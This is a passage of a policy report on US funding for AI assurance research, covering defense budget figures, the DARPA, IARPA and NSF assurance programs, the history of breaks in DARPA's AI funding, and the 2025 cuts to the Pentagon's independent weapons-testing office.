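Some reports greatly overstated the defense cuts. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* reported a $3.7 billion cut to basic research, and *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the cut at $3 billion. Neither figure can be right, because the whole basic research account held only $2.35 billion. Defense One attributed $2.6 billion of the cut to the Space Force, whose basic research budget is about $37 million. Both pieces relied on the first documents the White House released, which may explain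 the errors.

The official tables show cuts of $207 million to basic research and $1,072 million to applied research. The total cut is $1.28 billion, or 13 percent, not one-third. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) gives the same amounts. Harvard's early table instead shows applied research growing by 1.1 percent, apparently because it compares the new request with the president's previous request rather than with what Congress enacted.

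The proposal would affect defense research unevenly, which even the correct totals don't show. DARPA's basic research funding would grow by 12 percent and its applied research funding by 21 percent. Outside DARPA, basic research funding would shrink by 12 percent and applied research funding by 26 percent. The Army would lose about a quarter of its basic research money and 40 percent of its applied research money. Basic research funding would fall by about 12 percent in the Navy and 5 percent in the Air Force. These cuts would fall on the service research offices, the part of defense research that most resembles NSF.

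DARPA's increase is smaller if its share of the one-time money from the 2025 law is included. With that money, the agency has $4,789 million for fiscal 2026, and the request is 5 percent higher.

The last row of the table may matter most to the idea that big defense budgets shelter research. The president wants regular spending on research, development, test and evaluation to rise by half in one year, while basic and applied research shrink. With the money he hopes to get through reconciliation, the request totals $343.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The budget line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone would grow from $226 million to $54.6 billion. That is more than six times the whole request for basic and applied research, and 98 percent of it depends on reconciliation.

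If the military buys autonomous systems on that scale, it will have much more reason to want assurance. Some of the $54.6 billion might pay for assurance work. But the money is budgeted for prototypes (6.4), so that work would probably concern particular machines and be less likely to produce methods that others can use.

### Small lines and testing

The budget records also bear on whether being small protects a research line or exposes it. The Army has three lines with AI in their names, one each for basic research, applied research and advanced technology. Their combined funding has moved as follows:

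| | Three Army AI lines |
|---|---|
| Final amount, fiscal 2025 | $52.0 million |
| Requested, fiscal 2026 | $41.2 million |
| Enacted, fiscal 2026 | $68.2 million |
| Requested, fiscal 2027 | Nothing |

The Army may have moved this work to other lines, so the blank does not prove that it plans to stop. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's "Activities" line, which was supposed to pay for assurance tools, also has no money after fiscal 2025, but much of that office's funding has moved around in the tables. Relabeling does not explain every drop in the small lines. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which helped test TrojAI's detectors, has two research lines under its own name. They fell from $27.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $21.5 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $17.3 million.

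This evidence suggests that a program's small size does little to protect it from cuts in the president's request. Small size may help in Congress, which added $27 million to the Army's AI lines, a tiny sum for a defense bill. But three budget lines in one year are weak evidence for a general rule, and Congress may have been more interested in AI generally than in assurance.

The contrast is sharper in testing. The account for the independent operational test office would fall from $336 million to $112 million, a cut of two-thirds, while a line for test and evaluation science and technology would grow from $961 million to $3,834 million. That line covers testing technology of all kinds, and much of it may have nothing to do with AI. The administration wants to spend far more on test equipment and methods and much less on the office that independently judges the results, so it does not seem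 hostile to testing as such. This shift would be bad for assurance unless someone equally independent takes over the judging.

### What Congress has done with the request

Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. The armed services committees' bills would add slightly to the research and development total, but they only authorize spending. According to CSIS, some of the members who write the spending bills were resisting the president's proposed research cuts, and others were considering moderate cuts. That suggests the result will probably differ from fiscal 2026's but be closer to it than to the request.

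In the meantime, a continuing resolution is likely to shield NSF from the president's proposed cut and delay his proposed expansion of DARPA. At the previous year's level, NSF can keep spending at a rate of roughly $8.75 billion a year, more than double the request. DARPA has to wait for its $718 million increase and, normally, for permission to start new programs.

Late budgets have become a regular problem. Congress never passed a normal defense spending bill for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, it finished the bill that funds NSF in January, more than three months late and after a 43-day government shutdown. Zhang reported that a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security delayed the defense bill until early February. DARPA therefore waited longer for its money than NSF, at least that year.

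### Enacted money and awards

An enacted budget can make research money look safer than it is. It lets an agency spend the money, but officials still have to choose projects and sign awards, and the White House can interfere before they do. For example, Congress provided money for NSF's major construction projects in fiscal 2025, but the White House canceled it on the grounds that Congress had improperly labeled it as emergency spending.

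The Congressional Research Service warned in April 2026 that agencies' use of their fiscal 2026 budgets was "in flux," citing reports of grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts. It also noted that the White House's estimate of federal research and development spending for fiscal 2025 was 5 percent below the 2024 amount, even though Congress had kept funding flat. It could not determine why. Officials may have shifted money from research to other activities in accounts that pay for both, or the 2024 figure may have included money left over from earlier years.

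It is harder to establish how far each agency fell behind in making awards. NSF made 7,400 awards in fiscal 2025, but that total does not show how many came late or how many NSF would have made in a normal year. The Defense Department's budget tables do not count awards, and their "actual" column records how much the department had authority to commit, not how much it committed.

The nearest substitute is the preliminary data on obligations, which show $3.0 billion committed to defense basic research in fiscal 2025, compared with $2.5 billion enacted. These figures suggest no shortfall, but they may include the previous year's funds because the Defense Department has two years to commit its research money. This also means that a delayed award is not necessarily lost, since an office that signs few contracts in the spring can catch up in the fall or the following year. The delay can still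 be a problem for a professor who has to pay a graduate student in the meantime.

Lockheed Martin received its SABER contract 11 months after DARPA called for proposals, in the month the defense budget became law. The ban on new activities under stopgap funding may have delayed the contract, but ordinary negotiations or security requirements could also explain the wait.

### How much goes to assurance

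None of these totals reveals how much either agency spends on assurance. Adding up DARPA's known programs gives a rough minimum for fiscal 2026:

| Program | Known funding | Rough amount for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ANSR | $4 million for fiscal 2026 | $4 million |
| SABER | Three contracts worth up to $12.6 million, over about two years | $6 million |
| CLARA | Up to $2 million per team over two years; number of teams unknown | $10 million, if there are ten teams |
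| AIQ, SAFRON and AI Forge | No figure | Unknown |

The ANSR figure comes from Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), which took it from DARPA's budget documents. The CLARA figure is mostly a guess, and since the program was due to start in June 2026, part of its first-year cost will fall in fiscal 2027. The three rows with numbers add up to $20 million, about 0.5 percent of DARPA's budget. Including the missing programs, the true total is probably several tens of millions of dollars, and even $100 million would be only 2.3 percent of the budget.

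In fiscal 2026, DARPA put its basic research into a new budget line and requested about $360 million for it. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary of that line, lists AI assurance as one of many efforts in mathematics and computer science, alongside quantum technologies and the translation of old software into safer programming languages. It gives no separate amount for assurance. DARPA could therefore double its assurance spending or end it without visibly changing the totals that Congress votes on.

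ANSR's funding rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, then fell 79 percent to $4 million in 2026, even though DARPA's total budget barely changed that year. Forecast International attributes the drop to a reorganization of budget lines and, probably, to the program nearing its end, neither of which requires anyone to oppose the program.

No such estimate is possible for IARPA, whose budget is secret.

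NSF's closest equivalent was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it started in 2023 with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The program supported research on how to establish that a system with learned components is safe, including in conditions its designers did not foresee. DARPA's Assured Autonomy had a similar goal, but the NSF program had no military vehicle on which to test the research. NSF planned to spend about $20 million over two years and announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. The second and final application deadline was in January 2024. Some of the projects are probably still running, but it is unclear whether NSF intends to hold another round.

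NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program had about $10 million a year, perhaps half as much as the DARPA programs with known budgets, even though NSF's total budget is twice DARPA's. So DARPA seems to devote a considerably larger share of its budget to assurance. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, since NSF also funds work on verification and robustness through its ordinary computer science grants, for which no total exists. The figures also come from different years, and part of the NSF program's money came from a private donor whose support does not depend on Congress.

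## Does a stable agency mean steady support for a line of research?

DARPA has funded AI research continuously since the early 1960s, but it has often dropped particular lines of that research, sometimes resuming them years later. The five best-known interruptions came between 1969 and 2004. Two followed soon after the White House changed parties, but partisanship explains neither very well. Disappointing results, new directors and public controversy did more to cause the interruptions, and defense funding gives research little protection from any of the three.

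### The 1970s

In the 1960s, ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) gave a few laboratories a lot of money and asked for little in return. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI "with few specific objectives," according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

In November 1969, when the Vietnam War had made many people suspicious of the military's hold on universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, thought civilian agencies such as NSF should pay for the rest. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the department had already changed its policies to comply, and it kept the new ones. Several of its basic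 research programs in computer science moved to NSF.

The leading AI laboratories lost little money at first. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, recalled more paperwork and more development work, which made the research easier to defend. In its submissions to Congress, his office stressed what AI might do and said less about theory.

The deeper cuts came from inside the Defense Department, after AI failed to deliver what researchers had promised. Technology's Stories quotes one of them, Hans Moravec, who called the early promises to the agency "much too optimistic." In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the British government's research council. The Defense Department then set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. The shift hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which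 had built the well-known robot Shakey.

George Heilmeier, whose questions DARPA and IARPA still put to anyone proposing a program, became DARPA's director in 1975 and wanted milestones and a usable product from every project. By his own account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions, and he refused. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's spending at the start of the decade to about 40 percent under Heilmeier. Robert Kahn's work on computer networks did well in the same office because the military could already use it. The office's total budget stayed flat, so it did not reflect the change in support for AI.

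The clearest break in support came in speech recognition. In 1971, Roberts started a program to build computers that understood continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted the computers to understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words spoken by a few people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

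At the end of the first five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled at the outset exactly how to test the systems, so DARPA's managers and the researchers argued over whether the program had succeeded. DARPA did not fund the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, who had twice run the computing office, said later that the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it."

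Companies kept the research going. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon during the program, finished their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, then to an Exxon subsidiary. Exxon soon left the business, and in 1982 the Bakers founded Dragon Systems. DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, about eight years after it had stopped. It had learned to agree on test methods with the researchers in advance, and it held annual evaluations with the agency that became NIST, much as IARPA later did in TrojAI. DARPA gave Dragon a contract in 1986, and in 1997 Dragon released a dictation program that handled ordinary continuous speech.

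The damage from the funding cuts of the 1970s is easy to exaggerate. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the cuts fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote most of the memoirs. Membership of the main American AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, but this growth suggests that a field spread over many universities can keep growing when its largest funder loses interest.

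### Strategic Computing

DARPA's next big investment in AI was the Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983, with $1 billion planned over ten years. To win over the armed services, DARPA built it around three applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal funding for AI research, including this program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Three quarters of the growth was in applied research, and about 60 percent of the program's money went to industry.

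The contractors had trouble meeting their milestones, and the expert systems of the time, which applied hand-written rules to narrow subjects, proved less capable than their promoters had hoped. The program also changed every time someone new took charge. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding. His successor, Barry Boehm, arrived in 1989 and also doubted the field, but after visits from several of its leaders, he decided that it depended on DARPA's money and restored the funding. Meanwhile, Stephen Squires, the office's chief scientist, was steering the program toward supercomputers. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the program was absorbed into a government-wide initiative on high-performance computing after about 1990.

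DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director. Republicans held the White House for all but the last of those years, so party politics can't explain why AI lost its funding and got it back within about two years.

Roland and Shiman experienced this kind of turnover themselves. DARPA commissioned their history while Squires ran the office, but a later head decided that the agency should not sponsor it, changed his mind, then withdrew the money. Roland and Duke University covered the shortfall.

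Some of the work outlasted the program. In 1990, the military used one of the program's planning tools to move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. A former DARPA director reportedly thought this tool alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. But the market for specialized AI computers collapsed once cheaper workstations could do the same job.

### Total Information Awareness

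Congress itself ended the next program, Total Information Awareness. DARPA started it in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, to find signs of terrorist plots in huge collections of records such as airline tickets, visa applications and car rentals. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran it. By the end of that year, the program had agreed to fund 26 research projects. Their budgets came to about $140 million for fiscal 2003 and would have been about $169 million for 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*.

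The idea that the government would search everyone's records caused an outcry. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed requiring Congress to approve any use of the technology. Ted Stevens, a Republican, and Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, went further and removed all the program's funding (Government Executive, *Privacy advocates turn tide in homeland security debate*, 2003). The final text required DARPA to close Poindexter's office "immediately" (Congressional Record, *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, 2003). The House passed the bill by 407 to 15 (Nextgov, *Defense bill cuts IT funds by $200 million*, 2003), so bipartisan support for a defense bill did not protect this research program.

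Researchers on the program blamed DARPA for not explaining the program's uses and safeguards better, according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003). They may be partly right, but many people objected to its purpose as well as to how DARPA presented it.

Much of the research survived in less visible places. Congress let eight of the office's programs, most of them on translating and analyzing language, continue elsewhere in DARPA. It also allowed intelligence agencies to use similar tools for foreign intelligence and left alone a separate $64 million program of the same kind (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) cites press accounts that key projects moved to a group working mainly for the National Security Agency, where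 they got new names and kept their funding, often under the same contracts.

The Bush administration ended two research efforts on privacy safeguards after Congress acted. In one, Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center was developing a "privacy appliance" that would sit between analysts and the data, hide people's identities, show each analyst only the data they were allowed to see, and keep a permanent record to catch abuse. In the other, Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon was working on privacy protections for a project that looked for early signs of disease outbreaks. Congress had let the disease project itself continue. "It's very inconsistent what they've done," Lunt said in *Congress allowed end of two privacy-protecting research programs* (Sniffen, 2004).

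This is the most worrying precedent for AI assurance. The privacy work resembled assurance because it was meant to keep a powerful system within agreed limits, but it was also part of the program that caused the scandal. If the public turned against a military AI system, research on making that system reliable could lose its funding in the same way while other agencies kept developing it.

### Universities after 2001

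Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001. Over the next three years, DARPA's spending on computer science rose slightly, but the amount going to universities fell by 43 percent. The figures below are DARPA's own, from the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

| | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computer science | $546 million | $583 million |
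| Universities' part | $214 million | $123 million |
| Universities' work on intelligent software | $28 million | $8 million |
| Universities' work on computer security | $20 million | $4 million |

DARPA gave several reasons for the fall in university funding. More of the work was classified, and universities generally don't do classified research. Projects on intelligent software and fast computers had moved from research to building, which suits companies better. Closing Total Information Awareness had cost universities about $11 million a year. That $11 million and the losses in software and security add up to $47 million, roughly half of the total fall. The shift from designing supercomputers to building them probably accounts for much of the rest.

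Computer security is the closest of these subjects to AI assurance. After September 11, DARPA considered it so important that it classified more of the work, and university researchers lost most of their funding as a result. An agency that considers a subject important to security can therefore keep funding it while driving out the people who used to study it.

Researchers also complained that DARPA now decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue projects, which is a short time for basic research. DARPA reduced or ended work on sensor networks at as many as five universities and shifted it to military contractors. Deborah Estrin, who led such work at the University of California, Los Angeles, had no DARPA funding for the first time in 15 years. Many researchers turned to NSF, where computer science proposals more than doubled between fiscal 2000 and 2004 and the success rate fell to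 16 percent. DARPA was only partly responsible, because the leading departments had also hired 27 percent more faculty. The committee's staff could not separate the two effects.

The retreat took years to prove because total funding looked healthy. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005), an article for the field's own lobbying group, reports that computer scientists had been complaining since 2001 but had only anecdotes until DARPA answered a Senate committee's question in 2005. The House Science Committee then held a hearing, but it had no authority over DARPA, and the House committee with that authority had shown little sympathy.

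Tether's policy had defenders, including Kahn, who thought wartime demands on DARPA justified the change. The policy was not permanent. A later director, Arati Prabhakar, wanted to work more with university researchers, according to Penn Today's *Pentagon’s Research Arm Seeks Wider Relationship With University Scientists*.

### Which causes a defense budget protects against

| Break | Who decided | Main causes | Had the White House just changed parties? |
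|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | Congress | Public controversy | Yes |
| AI cuts of the 1970s | DARPA | Disappointment, new director | No |
| Strategic Computing, late 1980s | DARPA | New managers, disappointment | No |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Congress | Public controversy | No |
| University computer science, 2001–2004 | DARPA | New director, wartime priorities | Yes |

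A defense budget should protect research from partisan change better than from other causes of unsteady support, and partisan change hardly appears as a cause in this record. Opposition to the Vietnam War had already grown under a Democratic president before Richard Nixon took office in 1969. Tether did arrive with a new Republican administration, but DARPA's stated reasons concerned secrecy and the maturity of the projects.

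Researchers lost their funding for reasons other than partisan cuts. The protection may have prevented such cuts, or politicians may rarely have cared enough about military AI research to attack it.

A defense agency can keep its budget and still drop a program that disappoints its sponsors or that a new director doesn't want. Defense funding may also make controversy more likely, because people worry more about surveillance and weapons than about most civilian science. Secret budgets can then shelter some of the work, as they did in 2003, but that does little for a professor who wants to publish.

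These five cases are famous because something went wrong, so they probably make military funding look less steady than it was. DARPA, for example, funded networking research through the same decades, and that work led to the internet.

### Programs that end on schedule

A DARPA or IARPA program usually ends after three to five years, even if everyone is pleased with it. Its manager leaves at about the same time, so the person who knows the teams best is often not there to argue for a follow-on program. The agency may start a related program, but it chooses the new problem and holds a new competition.

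GARD's 48 months ran to about the end of 2023. The first known contracts for SABER, its nearest successor at DARPA, date from February 2026, about two years later. The work also requires different skills, since SABER's teams attack complete military vehicles, while GARD's mostly built defenses for models. None of SABER's three known lead contractors is among the organizations that DARPA credits with GARD's public tools. Some of GARD's researchers may be working as subcontractors or on other grants, but DARPA does not seem to have a new program devoted to the general defenses that GARD failed to produce.

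GARD's tools have mixed prospects. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the safest, because IBM started it before GARD and donated it in 2020 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. It can attract volunteers and companies that never had a DARPA contract. Armory, the testbed, is more at risk, because someone has to keep adding new attacks and kinds of model, or a good score will gradually stop meaning much. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over GARD's defensive technology, would be a natural place for this work, but its money for assurance tools may have run out.

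TrojAI left a better archive, NIST's collection of test models, but its teams have no obvious next program at IARPA. None of its four lead contractors is among the research teams for BENGAL, which studies other weaknesses of language models. Carnegie Mellon took part in both programs, but its Software Engineering Institute helped with testing in TrojAI rather than leading a research team. The break came at an awkward time, because TrojAI's researchers had just shown how badly their methods might work on large models.

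Assured autonomy has had more continuity. The Assured Autonomy, ANSR and CLARA programs all involve combining learned components with something engineers can verify. A researcher with broad enough skills could have moved from one to the next, but someone who only wanted to improve the monitors from the first program would have had to present the work as new each time.

### The case for fixed terms

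Defenders of this system can point out that ending programs frees money for risky new ones. With the roughly 250 programs it had in 2016, DARPA could start about 60 a year if programs averaged four years, but only about 30 if they averaged eight years at the same annual cost. Managers who know a program will end can also bet on an unlikely idea, because a mistake will not tie up the money for decades.

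Speech recognition supports both this view and the opposite one. Roberts could bypass an expert committee that thought the goal unrealistic, and the research eventually led to commercial products. Reviewers at a civilian agency might well have rejected it. The House Committee on Science noted that outside review brings in more opinions but tends to be more conservative. But DARPA was just as free to end the program, which it began in 1971 and stopped five years later, before the results were ready for the market.

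Ending programs has become more useful because AI now changes so quickly. If IARPA had committed in 2019 to ten years of finding Trojans in image classifiers, it would be working on a much less urgent problem today. Fixed terms can also be extended, as IARPA did with TrojAI. The case for ending programs is weaker for maintenance, such as keeping a testbed current. That work carries little risk and never finishes, so an agency that specializes in risky projects with an end date is poorly suited to it.

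NSF's awards are not much longer than DARPA's. NSF's ordinary research grants last about three years, and its main award for early-career faculty lasts five. DARPA planned its GARD program for four years, while its SABER and CLARA programs run for about two. DARPA's money is less secure within those periods, because teams must pass each phase to keep their funding. A doctoral student usually needs five or six years to finish, so neither agency's typical award covers a whole degree.

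NSF and DARPA differ more in what researchers can do after an award ends. A computer scientist can usually propose another project on the same subject to one of NSF's regular programs, but a DARPA researcher may find that no program on the subject exists. However, NSF turns down about four in five proposals, which limits the value of being able to apply again.

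## How far have political decisions since 2025 reached defense research and testing?

Political decisions since 2025 have hurt independent testing most. The Defense Department cut its operational test office by more than half and left most positions on its responsible-AI team empty. It also ended its social-science research and stopped work at some universities for reasons largely unrelated to the research. There is no sign that officials canceled a DARPA or IARPA assurance program for political reasons.

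### The order to shrink the test office

Federal law protects the independence of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, but does not set the size of its staff. In a May 27, 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and at most one senior executive, apparently counted among the 30 civilians. Within seven days, civilians who lost their posts were to receive layoff notices and all contractor support was to end.

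Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. The department has not given Congress the review. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the department acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) cites press reports of a still unproven allegation that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defense system.

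The memo put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Staff cuts can explain only a small part of that, because even cutting 100 civilian posts at $250,000 each would save just $25 million. The rest would have to come from contracts and other spending. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* put the office's total cost at roughly $377 million a year. Congress then gave the office $336 million for fiscal 2026, so most of the promised saving did not appear in that year's budget. The president's request for fiscal 2027 comes much closer to the promised saving.

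### Why sources disagree about the size of the cut

Accounts of the Pentagon testing office's reorganization differ on its initial size. A defense official told reporters it had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts, of which 106 were filled.

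| Starting figure | What it counts | After the order | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | People on staff: 82 civilians and 12 military | 45 | 52% |
| 106 | Filled civilian posts | 30 | 72% |
| 126 | Authorized civilian posts, including empty ones | 30 | 76% |

The order allowed slightly more military staff than the office already had, so the whole cut fell on civilians. The cut therefore looks smaller in counts that include military staff. The gap between 82 and 106 is harder to explain. Only one of the counts may include civilians on loan from the military services, whom the memo sent back to their employers. CBS News used another starting figure, 118 civilians.

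On any of these counts, the office lost a far larger share of its staff than the rest of the department. About 14 percent of the department's civilians left within roughly a year of Hegseth's arrival, and new hiring reduced the net loss to just over 10 percent, according to Defense One (2026).

The office has since regained some posts. It sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a stopgap spending law paused layoffs across the government, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By then it was back to 45 authorized civilian posts. GAO reports that the cyber unit fell from 10 posts to 5 and returned to 9, but the land warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January 2026.

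### What the office can no longer do

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the government, did much of the office's technical analysis. Days after the memo, the department ended all of IDA's tasks for the office. IDA's president told employees that IDA could not keep its workforce at its current size without the money, CBS News reported. Because IDA also ran the database of weapons test results, the office's own staff lost access to that data for about two months, GAO found.

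The office also oversees fewer programs. Its oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs in fiscal 2021 through 2024, and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's table shows that 173 is the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense took it to be the number before them. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, counts only the programs whose operational testing the office oversees, and that count fell from 251 to 152.

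The programs removed include the Army's new assault helicopter, its new standard rifle and several missile-warning systems. Some removals were routine, because testing was complete or the department had canceled or merged the programs. The office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Only these clearly represent lost scrutiny, and GAO's published figures do not show how many there were.

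GAO's main finding is that the remaining staff have too much work and sometimes lack the right expertise. The office's "action officers," who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their fields, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded problems. The officers had an interest in describing the cuts as harmful, but the staffing figures support their account. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find because the office that normally records these problems has shrunk.

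The order also removed the office's senior executives below the director. Their rank was roughly equal to that of a two-star general, which helped when they argued with the services. They also kept the office running steadily when administrations and directors changed, according to GAO findings quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

Outsiders now find it harder to judge the effects. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken its annual reports off its website. Members of Congress were demanding an explanation, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. POGO (2026) has archived copies. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, another Democrat, argue that the law requires an unclassified version. The passage they quote requires the director to send that version to Congress, which is not quite the same as posting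 it online.

### Can the services' own testers fill the gap?

The department defends the cuts by arguing that the Army, Navy and Air Force already test their own weapons. It said the order would end duplication, return the office to its original job of oversight and give the services "greater trust," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Hegseth later made a broader argument, saying the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier who waits five extra years for a thoroughly tested weapon has to fight with an older one in the meantime, and testers rarely account for that in their reports.

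Some former officials partly agree. One told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. This official was more worried that the department might later lower its testing standards. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, said that the office's work had expanded over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense," but he also valued the office as an honest broker in Congress.

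William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying in the Biden administration, disagreed with the department. He called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it can report their shortcomings to Congress. The Air Force's own testers might find the same problem but lack the influence to get it fixed. Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could carry out its legal duties.

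The military services can probably replace much of the labor but not the independence, because their testers work for the same organizations that want the weapons. Relying on them also works only if they keep their own testing capacity, and Warren and Norcross's 2026 letter refers to the services reducing it.

### What the cuts mean for AI

The evidence about AI is mostly indirect. The expertise gap GAO singled out was in electronic warfare, and critics name no removed program that is mainly an AI system. But the order eliminated the part of the office that worked on how to test AI.

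That part was the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It had sponsored work by seven research organizations, led by Virginia Tech, which Freeman and Kerr (2024) brought together in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*. A testing budget thus paid for assurance research at universities. IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* describes similar work for the office, including methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office therefore lost the directorate that commissioned this research and, at least for a time, one of the main groups that carried it out.

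The office had 126 posts in May 2025, but the units listed in GAO's staffing table accounted for 89 of them. The table covers the units that exist now, so the other 37 posts probably include the directorate for emerging technologies.

Six months before the order, the office had issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its first detailed rules for testing AI. The manual requires testers to keep test data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar conditions. It also requires testing the AI inside the complete system, with its human operators, and continuing to test after the system enters service.

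Someone has to judge whether a program has meaningfully followed such rules. Suppose the patrol boat's developers trained its network on summer pictures of one harbor, and the Navy then offers 10,000 pictures they have never seen as independent test data. If the new pictures come from the same harbor in the same month, testing on them would reveal almost nothing about how the network performs in fog or snow. An action officer who knows machine learning would ask where the pictures came from, but one who knows ships and has just inherited six extra programs might not.

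The manual also has a large gap because it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). An update is promised once test methods for them mature. Excluding them was reasonable in 2024, but the department's generative AI service has since reached a million users, and the office has lost the directorate most likely to write the update. It is unclear whether another unit has taken over the task.

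How quickly the department buys new technology adds to the concern. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier of acquisition," a faster route that skips many of the usual steps, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Many new AI systems may take it, but there is no public count.

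The department's research and engineering side still publishes guidance on testing AI, but the office that can independently criticize the results has become much weaker. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) gives test teams methods for autonomous systems. The web page introducing it covers continuous testing and runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates, as the monitor on the taxiing aircraft did.

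### How Congress responded

Congress created the test office in 1983 after a 91–5 Senate vote. Some Republicans doubted that the cuts were wise. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy," CBS News reported.

Congress tried to protect the office in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. According to the August 2026 letter from Warren and Norcross, Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and for contracts with research centers such as IDA. The next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's account by two-thirds. The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the secretary can argue that 30 people are enough. His memo described the smaller office as able to deliver its "core statutory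 function."

In the explanatory statement with the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress also gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO's review, which a Senate committee had requested, is still the best public account.

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised several matters for lawmakers to consider. They could state explicitly that the office's authority covers faster programs, set the rank of the office's deputies, and give the department its own database of test results. The next obvious chance is the fiscal 2027 authorization act, which was still unfinished in early December 2026.

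Congress has thus kept most of the office's money in place without restoring its staff. This seriously weakens the idea that defense budgets protect assurance work. The office had bipartisan origins, a permanent place in federal law and a budget that Congress supported, but the secretary could still remove most of its civilian staff with a two-page memo.

### Responsible AI at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

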